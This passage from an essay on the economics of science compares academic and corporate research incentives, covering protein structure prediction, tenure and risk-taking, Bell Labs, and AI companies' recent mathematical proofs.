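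Scientists may also share unfinished work if they get enough credit for it. Heesen uses a game-theoretic model in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* to argue that scientists who care only about credit will share in many cases, even if nobody forces them to. So secrecy in a field should depend on whether its researchers can get credit for publishing small steps. In machine learning they can, and AlQuraishi says researchers there typically share results every few months.

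### The two-year clock in protein prediction

Protein structure prediction moved much more slowly. AlQuraishi described a "two-year clock cycle" in which groups guarded their discoveries until the results of the next CASP contest, so each group had to work out for itself what others already knew.

A hypothetical example shows how much delay this could cause. Suppose a good method needs four advances, each building on the one before, and each made by a different group in six months. If every group publishes immediately, the method is ready in two years. If every group waits for the next contest, each of the first three advances takes two years to reach the others. The fourth takes another six months, for a total of six and a half years. A company that employs all four groups could finish in two years without publishing anything.

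Jinbo Xu's publications fit AlQuraishi's description. Xu released his method for predicting distances a few weeks before the 2018 results, after all the groups had submitted their predictions. DeepMind didn't share its method with rivals before the contest either. Its advantage was that about ten people could share everything with one another as they worked.

But ideas did spread between contests, including Xu's deep network and the first AlphaFold's methods, so the two-year cycle slowed academics without stopping them.

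Groups could have published at any time, but a high CASP ranking brought more credit than an early paper, so they had a reason to keep their work secret until the contest. AlQuraishi wanted to keep the contest and make results between contests more credible, so that researchers could get credit for them. He had built a standard dataset, ProteinNet, for this purpose, and he wanted groups to release their training code. A service called CAMEO already tested methods between contests, but he thought its proteins were often too easy.

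Structural biologists, who measure proteins, had a similar problem, and journals did a lot to fix it. Dasgupta and David cited them as an example of scientists who delayed sharing their data. Since 1999, according to Hill and Stein, most journals have required them to deposit the data when they publish. AlphaFold was trained on data from the archive that holds these deposits, so the change in publishing rules helped make DeepMind's success possible.

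### Does racing make the work worse?

Competition to publish first can also lead scientists to rush. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, where every structure has objective scores for how well it fits the experimental data. They estimated how important each protein would have seemed beforehand by predicting its citations from what was already known, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it.

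Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the structures of the more important proteins over two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move a structure from the middle of the range to the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might be harder to measure, which could also explain why their structures are of lower quality. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to measure a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so the groups have less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less as the proteins became more important, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole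 explanation. In a separate experiment, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

Later teams usually make up most of the lost quality, but they often have to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. In return, other scientists got the first version of an important structure about two months earlier.

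In Hill and Stein's study, the more careful work came from federally funded scientists whose job was to produce data for others to use. The study groups company scientists with academics because both want to publish first, so it doesn't show that companies do more careful work than universities.

### When is a risky project worth it?

Tenure affects which projects a junior professor can afford to attempt. Suppose that a safe research programme is certain to earn tenure, and give tenure a value of 1. A risky programme has a 15% chance of a breakthrough. The breakthrough also earns tenure and brings an extra reward B in fame, prizes and satisfaction. If there is no breakthrough, the professor loses the post and gets nothing. The risky programme is worth more on average only if:

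0.15 × (1 + B) > 1, which means B > 5.67

So the extra reward has to be worth more than five and a half times as much as the permanent job. Few professors would expect that, and one with a family or a mortgage would probably want even more to accept an 85% chance of losing the job.

Now suppose an organisation runs five such projects at once, each with an independent 15% chance, and keeps the staff of those that fail. The chance of at least one breakthrough is:

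1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

The organisation is more likely than not to get at least one success from its spending, and nobody has to risk a career. Five junior professors could run the same five projects and give their university department the same 56% chance of a breakthrough. But on average more than four of them would lose their jobs, so they would be unwise to try.

The model exaggerates the difference in several ways. A failed project often produces some useful papers. If failure still left a 50% chance of tenure, B would have to exceed only about 2.8. A professor can also run a safe project alongside a risky one. Companies sometimes lay off or reassign a whole team, and their projects are rarely independent. If all five projects relied on the same doubtful idea, the chance of a breakthrough could be as low as 15%.

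### How well do citations reward risk?

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) measures how often biomedical researchers choose unfamiliar topics. It maps the chemicals in nearly 6.5 million abstracts, linking two whenever they appear in the same abstract. A paper can repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical.

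Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed over the period, although the number of untried pairs of chemicals grew from 22 times the number of known pairs to 188 times. Most untried pairs are probably not worth studying, so the low share of new links doesn't by itself show that researchers were very cautious. Failed projects also don't appear in the data, so researchers must have taken more risks than the published papers show.

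Papers with only known links averaged 8.4 citations, compared with 11.0 for those with a new link and 12.9 for those with a new chemical. A scientist trying to maximize citations should therefore attempt a new link only if the project is at least 76% as likely as a safe one to end in a published paper. For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real odds are worse than that, and that the extra citations therefore don't make up for the risk.

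In the tenure model, the total reward for a breakthrough has to be 6.67 times the reward for a safe success, but the riskiest of these papers got only about 1.5 times as many citations as the safest. Most of the reward for taking risks would have to come from something other than citations. Prizes are a plausible source, because the winners of 137 prizes in chemistry and biomedicine introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did.

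Evans drew a conclusion similar to that of the five-project model. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), he said funders could encourage risk-taking by rewarding whole groups "like Bell Labs did in its heyday". They could also fund individual scientists rather than single projects, so that each could combine safe and risky work.

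### Recognition that arrives after the decision

Even when a novel project succeeds, the credit may come too late for tenure. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 papers from 2001. They searched each reference list for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and found such pairs in only 11% of papers. They classed a paper as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field for new pairs, giving more weight to pairs of journals from unrelated areas.

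Wang and colleagues found that, after 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the 1% most cited in their field, but were also more likely to be among the least cited tenth. When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%. They gained a clear advantage only in the fourth year, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain one.

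A junior professor who starts a novel project on arrival and publishes it in the fourth year will have only two years of citations when the tenure decision comes in the sixth. The journal's prestige may not help much either, because highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of average recent citations) was 17% lower than expected.

A 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann described a way of imaging a block of tissue inside an electron microscope, shaving off a very thin slice and imaging the block again. Researchers now use the method to trace connections between brain cells. The paper didn't reach the top 1% in biology until 2012, but Denk could wait because he worked at a Max Planck institute in Germany, where directors have permanent posts and long-term funding.

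The study may somewhat overstate the benefits of novelty, because its main analysis left out new journal pairs that no other paper used within three years. Novelty isn't always rewarded later, either. Liang and colleagues found that novel university papers in AI never caught up in citations.

### Funding that tolerates failure

A research funder can change a scientist's incentives without moving the scientist to a company. The best evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency and the largest funder in the field, mostly gives grants of three to five years for specific projects, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant. During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity,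 appointed scientists for five years at a time. They stayed at their universities and could change the direction of their research. HHMI's first review was lenient, and it gave the scientists it dropped time to find other funding.

HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, who would probably do well without its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists, then measured how each group's output changed.

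The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. They were also 35% more likely to publish papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more successes and more failures if they were taking more risks.

The HHMI evidence is the strongest here that academic incentives hold back good work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. HHMI also gives its scientists generous budgets and a prestigious title, which help them recruit good students. And it may have chosen scientists for promise that didn't show in their publication records.

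Two of the leading academics in the earlier cases, David Baker and Jennifer Doudna, were HHMI investigators when they did the work. Their success fits the idea that universities can compete when scientists have secure, flexible money. But even with this funding, Baker's group lost to DeepMind in 2018 and 2020.

### What changes after tenure

If fear of losing their jobs makes junior professors cautious, they should become more adventurous after tenure. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues compared the papers each of 12,611 American academics published in the five years before tenure with those from the five years after. The academics worked in 15 disciplines and got tenure between 2012 and 2015.

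Publication rates rose steeply and usually peaked the year before tenure. They then stayed near that peak in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, sociology, political science and business. Hardly anyone stopped publishing altogether, and more people doubled their output than stopped.

About two thirds of the academics studied started at least one new topic after tenure, though nearly all also continued an old one. The share of their papers with unusual combinations of references rose, but the share in the most-cited 5% of their field fell, as did the number of these highly cited papers per year.

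These results only partly fit the model. Novelty rose gradually, with no clear jump at tenure, so the rise may come with age or a growing reputation. The number of papers did change sharply. Tripodi and colleagues found no such change among people from similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe or to government laboratories, so the timing of tenure was probably responsible.

The fall in highly cited papers after tenure is evidence against the view that tenure leads to better work, but the sample probably exaggerates the fall. It includes only people who got tenure, which leaves out many junior professors whose risky projects failed, so work before tenure looks more successful than it was on average. Novel papers also take longer to gain citations.

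In laboratory sciences, tenure protects the professor but nobody else in the group. The students and postdocs still need papers, and the professor still needs grants to pay them. This may be why biologists keep publishing at the same rate after tenure while mathematicians, who need little more than time, slow down. A mathematician who publishes less may have become lazy or started on a much harder problem, and publication counts don't show which.

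### Large teams and grant applications

Individual credit makes large projects harder to staff. In most laboratory sciences, the first author of a paper is the person who did most of the work. Suppose five postdocs could each write a modest paper as first author or spend three years building one excellent program together. If hiring committees look for first authorships, four of the five may damage their careers by cooperating. They could share the first position, as 18 people at DeepMind did, but a committee would still have to work out what each had contributed.

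Academics can change these conventions when they have to, as the physicists who detected gravitational waves did. Particle physicists also work in huge collaborations, and their careers differ so much from those of other scientists that Tripodi and colleagues left them out of their study. But each of these collaborations was built around one expensive instrument that everyone needed, whereas protein researchers had their own small computers and could work alone.

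Company researchers care about credit too, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes result shows. But a salaried engineer can spend three years on one part of AlphaFold and keep the job even if someone else gets most of the credit.

Grants take up much of the time that academics could spend on research. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and government agencies, academics with federal grants estimated that administration, including proposals and reports, took up 44% of their research time on those projects. This figure is self-reported, and writing a proposal can help a scientist plan the work. But even 22% would put academics at a large disadvantage to DeepMind's researchers, who do little administration.

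Low success rates make this worse. At the National Science Foundation's 2025 rate of 19%, an average applicant needs about five proposals to win one grant. Assuming each proposal takes four weeks to write, winning a grant takes about 21 weeks of work.

Competition for grants probably makes scientists more cautious as well as busier. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kevin Boudreau and others in which reviewers gave systematically lower scores to very novel medical research proposals. The reviewers may have been right about some of them. But a professor who has to win several grants in a row will learn to propose work that reviewers already find convincing.

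### What independence protects

Tenure can also protect people who work on one problem for years without results. Foster and colleagues mention Andrew Wiles, who was already a professor at Princeton when he began seven years of work on Fermat's last theorem. Princeton could not have fired him for failing. He told almost no one about the work, which also shows how the priority rule encourages secrecy. Their other example is Frederick Sanger, who spent years developing a way to read DNA at a British government laboratory, so a permanent post outside a university can provide the same protection.

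Neural networks, the technology behind AlphaFold and today's language models, are the best-known example of an unfashionable idea that survived in universities. From the mid-1990s, most machine learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to analyse and often worked better with the small datasets of the time. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal kept working on neural networks, and no manager could reassign either of them. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, began funding a small programme led by Hinton, and in 2012 his group's network transformed image recognition.

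An industry lab also did some of the most important early work. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built neural networks that could read handwritten digits. Banks used them to process a substantial share of American cheques. Although the team's product worked, the team broke up after AT&T split into three companies in 1996, and LeCun later moved to New York University. The lab was able to develop the idea, but its researchers depended on decisions that had little to do with science.

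This story may be unrepresentative, because people remember the unpopular ideas that turned out to be right. Tenure also protects people who spend decades on ideas that were unpopular for good reason, and nobody has counted them. The drug companies' neglect of protein structure shows that managers can miss good ideas too, but one manager's mistake matters less if other organisations can pursue the idea. For example, the leaders of the public genome project rejected whole-genome shotgun sequencing, but Celera adopted it.

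The strongest argument for academic independence is that it lets many people pursue different ideas at once. If 20 professors each pursue a different idea with a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%, compared with 56% for the company's five projects. But the professors have to be willing to take the risk. Many of the professors in Tripodi and colleagues' study got tenure between six and fourteen years after their doctorates, so by then they had already spent much of their careers learning to choose projects that would earn them tenure.

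## Why do some companies pay for basic science?

Tenure and grants give academics reasons to be cautious, but companies have a better reason to avoid basic research altogether. Most people who benefit from a basic discovery never pay the company that made it. Economists call the share of a discovery's value that the discoverer can capture its appropriability, and for basic research it is usually small.

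### The case against paying

Basic research often turns out to be useful in several fields, but a company probably does business in only a few of them, a problem the economist Richard Nelson described in 1959. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect companies to spend too little on research: the work is risky, other people can use the results, and a result costs the same to produce however many people use it.

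Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of a discovery worth $200 million to everyone who uses it:

Average value to everyone: 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million

Average value to a company that captures 15%: 0.15 × $40 million = $6 million

The project is worth doing, but the company loses $4 million on average. It would have to capture more than 25% of the value to make a profit.

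Selling the knowledge is hard because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, a test shows that some metal resists heat. A patent might bring in money from people who use that metal, but the result may also lead another inventor to test related metals, and no workable law could make everyone pay for such help. The problem is worst for basic research because it is used mainly in further research.

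Ordinary insurance can't remove the risk either, because a company that gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Arrow thought the best private solution was a large corporation that runs many small projects and so in effect insures itself.

Nelson later concluded that most of his argument had held up. The important exception, which he acknowledges in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, is that companies and universities can patent some basic results. He sees this largely as a problem, since society gains most when anyone can build on those results.

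### How Bell Labs got around it

AT&T's Bell Labs is the best-known exception to Arrow's prediction. It opened in 1925, and for nearly six decades it got steady money from a levy on the revenues of most of AT&T's local telephone companies. State regulators approved the arrangement (National Research Council, *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research*, 2006). AT&T had a regulated monopoly, so customers couldn't leave for a cheaper company that did no research. A few pennies of every dollar they spent on long-distance calls went to research and development (Riordan, *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, 2010).

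AT&T could also use an unusually wide range of discoveries. It ran the network and made and repaired the equipment, so better materials, mathematics or electronics were likely to help somewhere. DuPont had a similar advantage with nylon, which came out of its basic research on polymers. Nylon was useful in textiles, cars and military equipment, and DuPont did business in all three.

Bell Labs' work on the transistor combined freedom with a practical goal. William Shockley's group had tried and failed to build an amplifier from a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity only under some conditions. In 1946 Shockley asked John Bardeen to find out why the attempt had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were keeping the electric field out of the material. Managers then let him and Walter Brattain study those electrons for more than a year, and in November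 1947 a lucky observation led them to the first transistor.

Making transistors in quantity also required metallurgists. Those at Bell Labs learned to purify germanium until it contained as little as one part in 10 billion of impurities (Arora and Belenzon, 2023, *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*). A university could have hired a physicist like Bardeen, but it probably would not have had metallurgists nearby working on the same device.

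Bell Labs also produced information theory, the laser, the solar cell and communications satellites. The National Research Council counted six Nobel Prizes for the lab's basic science by 2006. Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of the lab, puts the total at 11 in an article quoted in Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?* (2026). He says the lab had about 25,000 employees and a $2 billion budget in the early 1980s. But the National Research Council reports only about 1,200 researchers in the Bell companies in 1981, so even at Bell Labs, research was a small part of a large development operation.

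Arrow calculated that a monopolist has less reason to fund an invention than an outside inventor selling to a competitive industry, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. If a cheaper process raises a monopolist's yearly profit from $60 million to $100 million, the invention is worth $40 million a year to it. An inventor who licensed a big enough improvement to a competitive industry could collect the full $100 million in royalties. Arrow allowed that a monopolist might still have more reason to invent if it could keep more of the benefit.

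AT&T's record fits both parts of this argument. The company could afford the research, but Butler (2010), in a reply also titled *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, says it often delayed introducing its innovations, which let it earn an adequate return on them and spread out disruptive changes. Its engineers first thought of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one only in the late 1970s, though regulators caused some of that delay.

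Outsiders got much of the benefit of AT&T's research after a 1956 antitrust settlement forced the company to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on those patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T still dominated its own market. In this case, much of the value that Arrow expected a discoverer to lose went to the new semiconductor industry.

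### The decline of company science

Most large American companies have since moved away from science. Arora and Belenzon measured this shift in several ways. The first three rows of the table are relative to company sales, with the starting year set to 100. The later figures in these rows are approximate.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 100 (1980) | 50 (2015) |
| Patents | 100 (1980) | 110 (2015) |
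| Award-winning scientists and engineers employed | 100 (1985) | 40 (2015) |
| Research as a share of all business R&D | About 30% (1985) | Under 20% (2015) |
| DuPont's papers per year | 749 (1994) | 245 (2015) |
| DuPont's US patents per year | About 1,600 (1994) | Nearly 3,500 (2012) |

In the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. In basic physics, the share of papers written by company authors fell from about 10% in 1988 to less than 3% in 2005, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science*.

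Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, think greater secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason companies publish less research. They found that the value attributable to a company's scientific research also fell between 1980 and 2006, while the value attributable to its patents held steady. The fall in the number of award-winning scientists at companies is further evidence, since it is harder to hide the employment of a prize-winner than to withhold a paper.

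These figures seem to conflict with official statistics showing that companies funded 34% of American basic research in 2024. But several of them measure science relative to sales or total R&D, both of which grew enormously, so companies can spend more on science even as its share falls. The figures also stop by 2015, before most of the growth in AI research.

Universities had meanwhile become a better substitute for in-house research. In the 1920s and 1930s, the companies most inclined to do their own science worked in fields such as electronics and polymer chemistry, where American universities lagged. After the Second World War, federal money built up the universities, and companies could hire their graduates and read their papers instead.

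Rivals were also getting more out of published company research, which worsened the problem Arrow described. By Arora and Belenzon's measure, a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its science at about the same low rate in 1985. By 2015, the company's own rate had risen roughly fivefold and the rivals' rate tenfold.

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015), in *Killing the Golden Goose?*, link the decline in corporate science to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of products, which leaves them fewer ways to use a surprising result. Government purchasing also became more competitive. During the Cold War, a company that did the best research could often expect a large order without having to compete for it. Orders placed without competition fell from nearly 60% of government contracts in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s.

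In *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, a 2026 Fuqua School of Business interview, Arora says the companies were mostly acting rationally, although the wider economy lost something.

### Universities discover, companies develop

A division of labour has replaced the big company laboratory. Universities do most of the science, start-ups turn some of it into technology, and large companies test, make and sell the products. For example, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, did some of the basic research behind the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. BioNTech, Moderna and other start-ups worked out how to deliver the RNA safely, and Pfizer ran trials and manufactured the vaccine it had developed with BioNTech.

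Patents show that companies depend heavily on outside research. In 1997 Francis Narin and colleagues reported that 73% of the scientific papers cited in American companies' patents came from universities, government laboratories and other public institutions. The National Science Board's figures for patents issued in 2024 show a similar pattern. Citations measure this dependence only roughly, because lawyers and patent examiners add some of them and inventors may use papers without citing them. But even if the error were large, public institutions would still be well ahead of companies as a source of this research.

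Arora thinks the arrangement works well for drugs and software but badly for things like advanced materials, where start-ups face many years of uncertainty about both the science and the market. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* that specialisation may have helped some sectors but has left a gap in others. A company that gives up its own research may also lose the ability to recognise good outside ideas, which makes it harder for start-ups to find a buyer.

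### When should a company take over?

In 2008, the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein published a model of the handover of research from universities to companies. In their model, universities differ from companies by letting scientists choose what to work on. A company can tell scientists what to do, but it has to pay them more to accept that.

In a hypothetical example, a line of research needs three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and completing all three is worth $100 million. A company can carry out each step for $7 million. A university can do it for $2 million, but its scientists have only a 60% chance of working on the step instead of something that interests them more.

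The calculation starts with the last step, where the company's average gain is 0.5 × 100 − 7 = $43 million and the university's is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 2 = $28 million. The company should therefore do the last step, and reaching it is worth $43 million. Replacing the $100 million with $43 million gives the values for the second step, and the result is used the same way for the first.

| Step | Value if it succeeds | Average gain, company | Average gain, university |
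|---|---|---|---|
| Third | $100 million | $43 million | $28 million |
| Second | $43 million | $14.5 million | $10.9 million |
| First | $14.5 million | $0.25 million | $2.35 million |

The university should do the first step and the company the other two. Early on, the payoff is too remote to justify paying scientists to give up the freedom to choose what they work on. Later, it becomes too expensive to let them switch to other research.

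DeepMind's work on proteins fits the model quite well, since the company entered the field after academics had done much of the groundwork. But the model is unfair to universities because it assigns no value to what scientists discover while pursuing other questions. CRISPR gene editing, for example, came from people who were studying bacteria for other reasons.

The assumption that scientists will accept less money for more freedom has some support. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received as they finished their postdocs. He compared offers to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Offers that allowed more scientific freedom, such as the right to publish, generally paid less. A company can therefore recover part of the cost of basic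 research through lower salaries, or use the research to attract people whom money alone would not. According to Riordan, Shockley and Bardeen, for example, would otherwise have gone straight into universities.

### What AI companies get out of it

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations offered the company no obvious financial return. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* (2026) says the problem has "no clear practical value". OpenAI published the proof for anyone to use and said it didn't intend to claim the $1 million prize.

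But OpenAI doesn't need to earn anything from the theorem, because its product is the model. A model that can keep a long argument consistent might also be better at writing software or analysing contracts, and OpenAI can sell it for all of those uses without giving anyone else a copy. Few companies since AT&T have had so many ways to use a general improvement. OpenAI can therefore capture a fairly large share of the value of the system that found the proof, even though it can capture very little of the value of the proof itself.

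OpenAI said it did the work to evaluate a new model that was doing unusually well on its existing tests, to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and to help scientists. The first reason is convincing because a model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, and a computer can check the proof. But one famous success is a poor measure of general ability, and a long list of problems would be a better test.

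Publicity must have been a motive too. OpenAI could have tested the model without announcing the result the morning after Buckmaster and Alpöge posted theirs. "Informing the world" about upcoming models is hard to distinguish from advertising them. Arora and Belenzon note that companies have long used research as a signal to investors, regulators and customers.

At public prices, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost roughly 0.01% of what OpenAI committed to spend on computing in 2026. That would be a reasonable price for a test or an advertisement, even if the mathematics turned out to be useless.

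Recruitment was probably more important for DeepMind's protein work. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi predicted that the most ambitious people in the field would now look for jobs at DeepMind rather than drug companies such as Roche or GSK.

Like the industrial laboratories of the 1920s, AI companies also do their own basic research, partly because universities can't afford to do it on large models. But rivals can still use the results. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, built competing businesses on the language-model design that Google's researchers had published. This risk may be why AI companies now publish less about how their models work.

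### Why did drug companies neglect protein structure?

By Arrow's reasoning, drug companies should have been more willing than Alphabet to pay for protein structure prediction, since they could make more use of it. To convey how strange their neglect was, AlQuraishi imagined a drug company winning the main image-recognition contest while technology companies barely noticed. He thought this would be absurd, because technology companies fund broad research on problems close to their business.

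He accused the drug companies of shrinking their laboratories while building up huge sales forces. He thought their lack of interest in basic questions also drove away new machine learning PhDs, which left the companies even less able to see what they were missing. He made an exception for some smaller, newer companies, such as Atomwise.

The drug companies have a decent defense, some of it in AlQuraishi's own essay. He wasn't sure the 2018 contest showed any progress toward the accuracy drug design requires. A company interested in one protein could pay to measure that protein's structure, while a general prediction method, if it became public, would have helped the company's competitors just as much.

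Waiting also cost drug companies little. Alphabet and publicly funded scientists paid for the work, and once DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, the companies could use what they had declined to develop. Arrow would expect a sensible company to behave this way, but that doesn't rebut AlQuraishi's complaint that the companies' neglect may have set biology back decades. Waiting has become riskier now that Alphabet has its own drug design company and shares less of its work.

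Whether a company pays for basic science seems to depend less than one would expect on how much it can use the answer. Drug companies had more use for protein structures than DeepMind did, but DeepMind had more to gain from showing that its methods could solve a hard scientific problem.

### When profits or priorities change

The breakup of AT&T in 1984 ended the arrangement under which local telephone companies supported Bell Labs. The number of researchers at AT&T and its successor companies still rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 in 2001. The kind of research changed before the number of researchers fell. AT&T now had to compete on price, and Riordan says managers found it increasingly hard to justify work that might not pay off within several years.

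Research funding later depended on how well each new company did. Lucent, which inherited most of Bell Labs in the mid-1990s, spent about 1% of its revenue on the laboratory, so the research budget shrank when revenue fell. Headcounts can be a late and misleading sign that a company is abandoning basic science, because a laboratory can keep all its researchers but stop letting them spend a year on a subject like surface electrons.

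A company can change its priorities without being in financial trouble, as DeepMind did when it reassigned most of the AlphaFold team. AI companies may similarly lose interest in mathematics. The work costs them so little that a bad year probably wouldn't end it, but a famous theorem is useful as a test or an advertisement only while most models can't prove it. Once every leading model can, a company will have much less reason to spend millions of dollars on the next theorem, however much mathematicians want the answer.

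## What happens to academic science when companies get there first?

Companies that publish their findings can help academics a lot, even if they soon lose interest in the problem. In July 2021 DeepMind and the publicly funded European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein with a known sequence.

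Before AlphaFold, measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reported confident predictions for 58%. Without DeepMind, biologists might have waited another two to seven years for predictions this good. By DeepMind's count, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the AlphaFold database by November 2025. That count presumably includes people who looked up a single protein, so it is a better measure of the predictions' reach than of the discoveries made with them.

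AlphaFold's predictions don't seem to have left experimenters with less to do. DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. It found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these tended to be less similar to known ones. Busy laboratories are probably quicker to adopt new tools, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase.

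AlphaFold seems to have drawn new people into the field as well. Several of the strongest prediction programs since 2021 came from newcomers, such as the Japanese chip company behind PEZYFoldings, the start-up Chai Discovery and ByteDance. All three are companies, though, and nobody has counted how many academics changed fields because of AlphaFold.

In mathematics, an early result is useful mainly because other proofs depend on it. Number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its extension to Dirichlet L-functions. One of these theorems concerns Gary Miller's 1976 quick test for whether a large number n is prime. The test tries small numbers one at a time, and any try may reveal that n is not prime. Eric Bach later showed that, if the extended hypothesis holds, trying the numbers up to 2(ln n)² is always enough to detect a non-prime. For a 100-digit number,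 that means at most about 106,000 tries.

Alpöge's proof made this guarantee unconditional, though hardly anyone can explain the proof yet. The practical gain is small because everyday programs already use faster versions with a tiny chance of error.

Critics of the companies worry about openness, human understanding, academic careers and independent scrutiny. Researchers have measured how much less companies disclose than universities do, and how many academics leave for companies. Most of the other harms are still only predicted.

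### Will researchers stop sharing ideas?

On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao warned that mathematicians might stop telling one another about promising problems to protect their own projects. He argued that AI had made many problems easy, but that it was hard to tell which ones, partly because companies kept their failures secret. This made a good problem that nobody else had noticed very valuable. He said that even a rumour could now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original project had time to develop.

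Suppose a mathematician has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone, and a 60% chance if she discusses it openly with colleagues. But open discussion also brings a 60% chance that a company hears about the problem and finishes first. Her chance of getting the credit then falls to 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, which is below the 30% she has alone. She therefore has an incentive to keep quiet, even though the problem is far more likely to get solved if she talks.

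Any correct proof adds to knowledge, no matter who finds it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this common argument in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He thinks that anyone who values mathematical truth for its own sake should welcome AI's ability to find and confirm it. But this doesn't answer Tao's worry that people will stop sharing unfinished ideas. The secrecy that follows one company proof could keep several other theorems from being proved.

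So far Tao's warning is a prediction based on one well-documented case, the Navier–Stokes dispute. Nobody has measured whether mathematicians share less than they used to. Academics kept secrets from one another before the companies arrived, as the protein groups did between contests. Companies also have reasons to want openness, since Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis began with an announcement by OpenAI. In October, OpenAI partly met Tao's complaint about hidden failures by disclosing how many problems its model had tried.

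Some mathematicians are already considering precautions. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that departments could let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. Applicants would then not have to describe their best ideas to strangers or write plans that AI might make obsolete before the job began.

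There is better evidence that companies themselves have become less open. In April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind researchers, the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its rules on publication. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic had to wait six months, a long time in machine learning, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind said its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish.

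### Solving a problem and explaining it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration on 11 September that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because people could rarely do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until students could learn it from a textbook.

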